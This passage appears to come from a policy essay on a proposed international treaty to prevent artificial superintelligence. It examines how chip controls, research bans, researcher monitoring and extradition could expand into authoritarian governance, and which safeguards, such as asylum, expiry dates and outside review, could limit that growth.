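If he is right about such a technology, a refuge could not protect the people who fled to it. Someone who escaped censorship by moving to a state outside the regime would die with everyone else if a pandemic began there, or if developers there built an ASI and lost control of it. *The Time of Perils* (2025) uses theories of international relations to argue that humanity, if it survives, is likely to come under a world system of governance, and that such a system would significantly reduce the risk of extinction.

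Some states that stay outside a treaty are tyrannies, and their people may gain nothing from their government's right to stay out. Syria's absence from the Chemical Weapons Convention protected Assad's arsenal but not the people he gassed. North Korea says it is outside the NPT, but it does not let its citizens leave, and few foreigners would seek shelter there. The loss is greatest when the states that would have stayed out are free and willing to admit foreigners.

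Bostrom's pandemic example is troubling because the state he would coerce might be a free country. Because its freedom would be the source of the danger, it would have to install "continuous surveillance and control of its citizens", or something equally reliable. He acknowledges that global governance would create a "single point of failure". A harmful ideology that captured it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He does not say whether his hypothesis is true, or whether the dangers it describes outweigh those of surveillance and global governance.

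Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their plan would help authoritarians. They accept that governments could abuse central control of AI hardware, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable ASI might leave it in the hands of between one and ten people. This is a good reason to prefer some agreement to none, but it does not show that the agreement needs all the powers in their draft, or that a state that leaves must lose all its larger clusters.

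### How much refuge a narrow rule removes

A rule that applies everywhere may take very little freedom from people. Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a chemist who wants to make sarin has almost nowhere to go, but this leaves political refugees no worse off. People lose more freedom as members control more activities.

| What members control everywhere | Who loses a refuge | What people can still find by moving |
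|---|---|---|
| Making one thing, such as nerve gas or very large AI models | Governments and companies that want to make it | Different laws on almost everything else |
| Trade in the equipment for making it | Also hospitals, universities and firms that use the equipment for other purposes | Different laws, but perhaps no equipment |
| Research, teaching and publication | Also scientists, teachers and students in the field | Freedom to study and write about other subjects |
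| Movement of people | Anyone whom a member government accuses | Little protection from that government |

How far down this list a regime must go depends largely on how many people could do the dangerous thing. If anyone could make a bomb from glass and a battery, governments would have to watch everyone. Bostrom imagines making every citizen wear a device that sends sound and video to monitoring stations, which he calculates would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Training the most advanced AI currently requires thousands of expensive chips, so inspectors can focus on a limited number of buildings.

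### From chips to people

The draft begins with controls on machines, but each control gives governments a reason to want another. Members would register every chip in a cluster above the limit, update the register at least every 90 days, and get approval before moving any AI chips. To find hidden clusters, governments could use sales records, electricity data, interviews and sting operations.

Chip tracking would soon fail if training methods kept improving at the present rate, because the size of cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink by a factor of three each year. It would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. MIRI's summary of the draft puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so an ordinary home computer would reach the limit after about three and a half to four and a half years in total. Scher and colleagues do not want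 governments to monitor home computers, and this is one of their main reasons for restricting research.

The research restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient chips. Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The technical body can change what is restricted. In an emergency, its head can make changes immediately, which last thirty days unless the council extends them. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents, including the rule that some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the export controls that treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996.

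A ban on research requires governments to know what researchers are doing. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, monitor their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ a few thousand researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and perhaps a million work for the most relevant hardware companies. Scher and colleagues say that governments could extend monitoring to chip designers and engineers if they were willing to pay for it.

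The last step would be to pursue people across borders. The draft has no article on extradition, but it requires every member to punish prohibited research, and a footnote suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. States usually extradite someone only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. If every country had the same research crimes, that rule would no longer protect anyone accused of them. A government that wanted to silence a critic who was a computer scientist could then accuse him of prohibited research and request his extradition.

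The conditions for ending the regime could multiply too. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might keep the restrictions until they have also dealt with unemployment, concentrations of power and other problems linked to AI. Few governments could ever say they had solved all of these. *Stable totalitarianism* lists efforts to reduce other global risks among the possible new routes to lasting tyranny.

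This growth is possible but not inevitable. The NPT has been in force since 1970, and its inspectors still check nuclear material without controlling what physicists teach. After discovering Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA sought wider access through an additional agreement, drawn up in 1997, that each state could accept or refuse. The draft's council could widen its powers without asking the other members, which makes its growth harder to stop.

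### Which safeguards would survive two powers

If the United States and China control a regime, they can ignore or repeal any safeguard that depends only on their goodwill. A safeguard is more likely to last if other states can carry it out themselves, or if the two powers' rivalry helps sustain it.

If the scope were fixed, the council could adjust numbers, such as the training limit, but would need each party's consent to add a new kind of control, such as one over speech or travel. The amendment rule would need the same protection, or the council could rewrite it. The two powers could still press governments to accept new controls, but a legal right to refuse would at least force them to press each government separately, and a large country might hold out.

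Because the council acts by consensus, either power could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely, but if the restrictions had expiry dates, either could end them by blocking renewal. This would help people who live under the rules when the two powers disagree, but not when both find the rules useful. Renewal can also become a habit even when they don't both find the rules useful, as it has with the Security Council committee that monitors Resolution 1540.

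An expiry date on the whole agreement would be dangerous, because one power could win other concessions by threatening to let the ban on ASI lapse. It would be safer to put expiry dates only on the most intrusive measures, such as interviews with researchers, and leave the limit on training in place.

Outside review would be the easiest safeguard for the two powers to defeat. Judges whom the council did not appoint could hear complaints about inspections, amendments and attacks, but nobody could make either power obey their rulings. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Reviewers would also need information, and the draft promises only the United States and China access to everything the technical body learns. An independent panel with the same access could still publish its findings,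 which would help other governments decide whether to co-operate.

Protected asylum has a better chance, because each state can offer it on its own territory without the council's permission. The draft already requires members to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to people who report violations, and to their families. It has no comparable protection for a researcher who says the regime is persecuting him. Members could add a right for anyone accused of a research crime to be tried in the country where he has taken refuge, and a ban on sending people to countries that would punish them for their opinions. People protected this way would still have to obey the training limit, so the protection would reduce safety only slightly.

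The two powers could press states to give up fugitives, much as the United States pressed governments not to hand over Americans to the International Criminal Court. But a refugee needs only one safe country, so the pressure would have to work almost everywhere to remove that protection.

Decision rights would let states vote on rules they must follow whether or not they sign. The Montreal Protocol is a useful model. Since its 1990 amendment, if the parties cannot all agree on tighter controls, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI regime could similarly require a majority of the states outside its council, and could count the votes of non-parties that accept inspections.

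The United States and China would have little reason to accept this from countries they can easily coerce. They might accept it from the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies supply the machines and factories that the chip controls depend on. Scher and colleagues expect the council might admit states with such leverage. A poor country with no chip industry would have nothing comparable to bargain with, so it would get a vote only if the states with leverage insisted on it.
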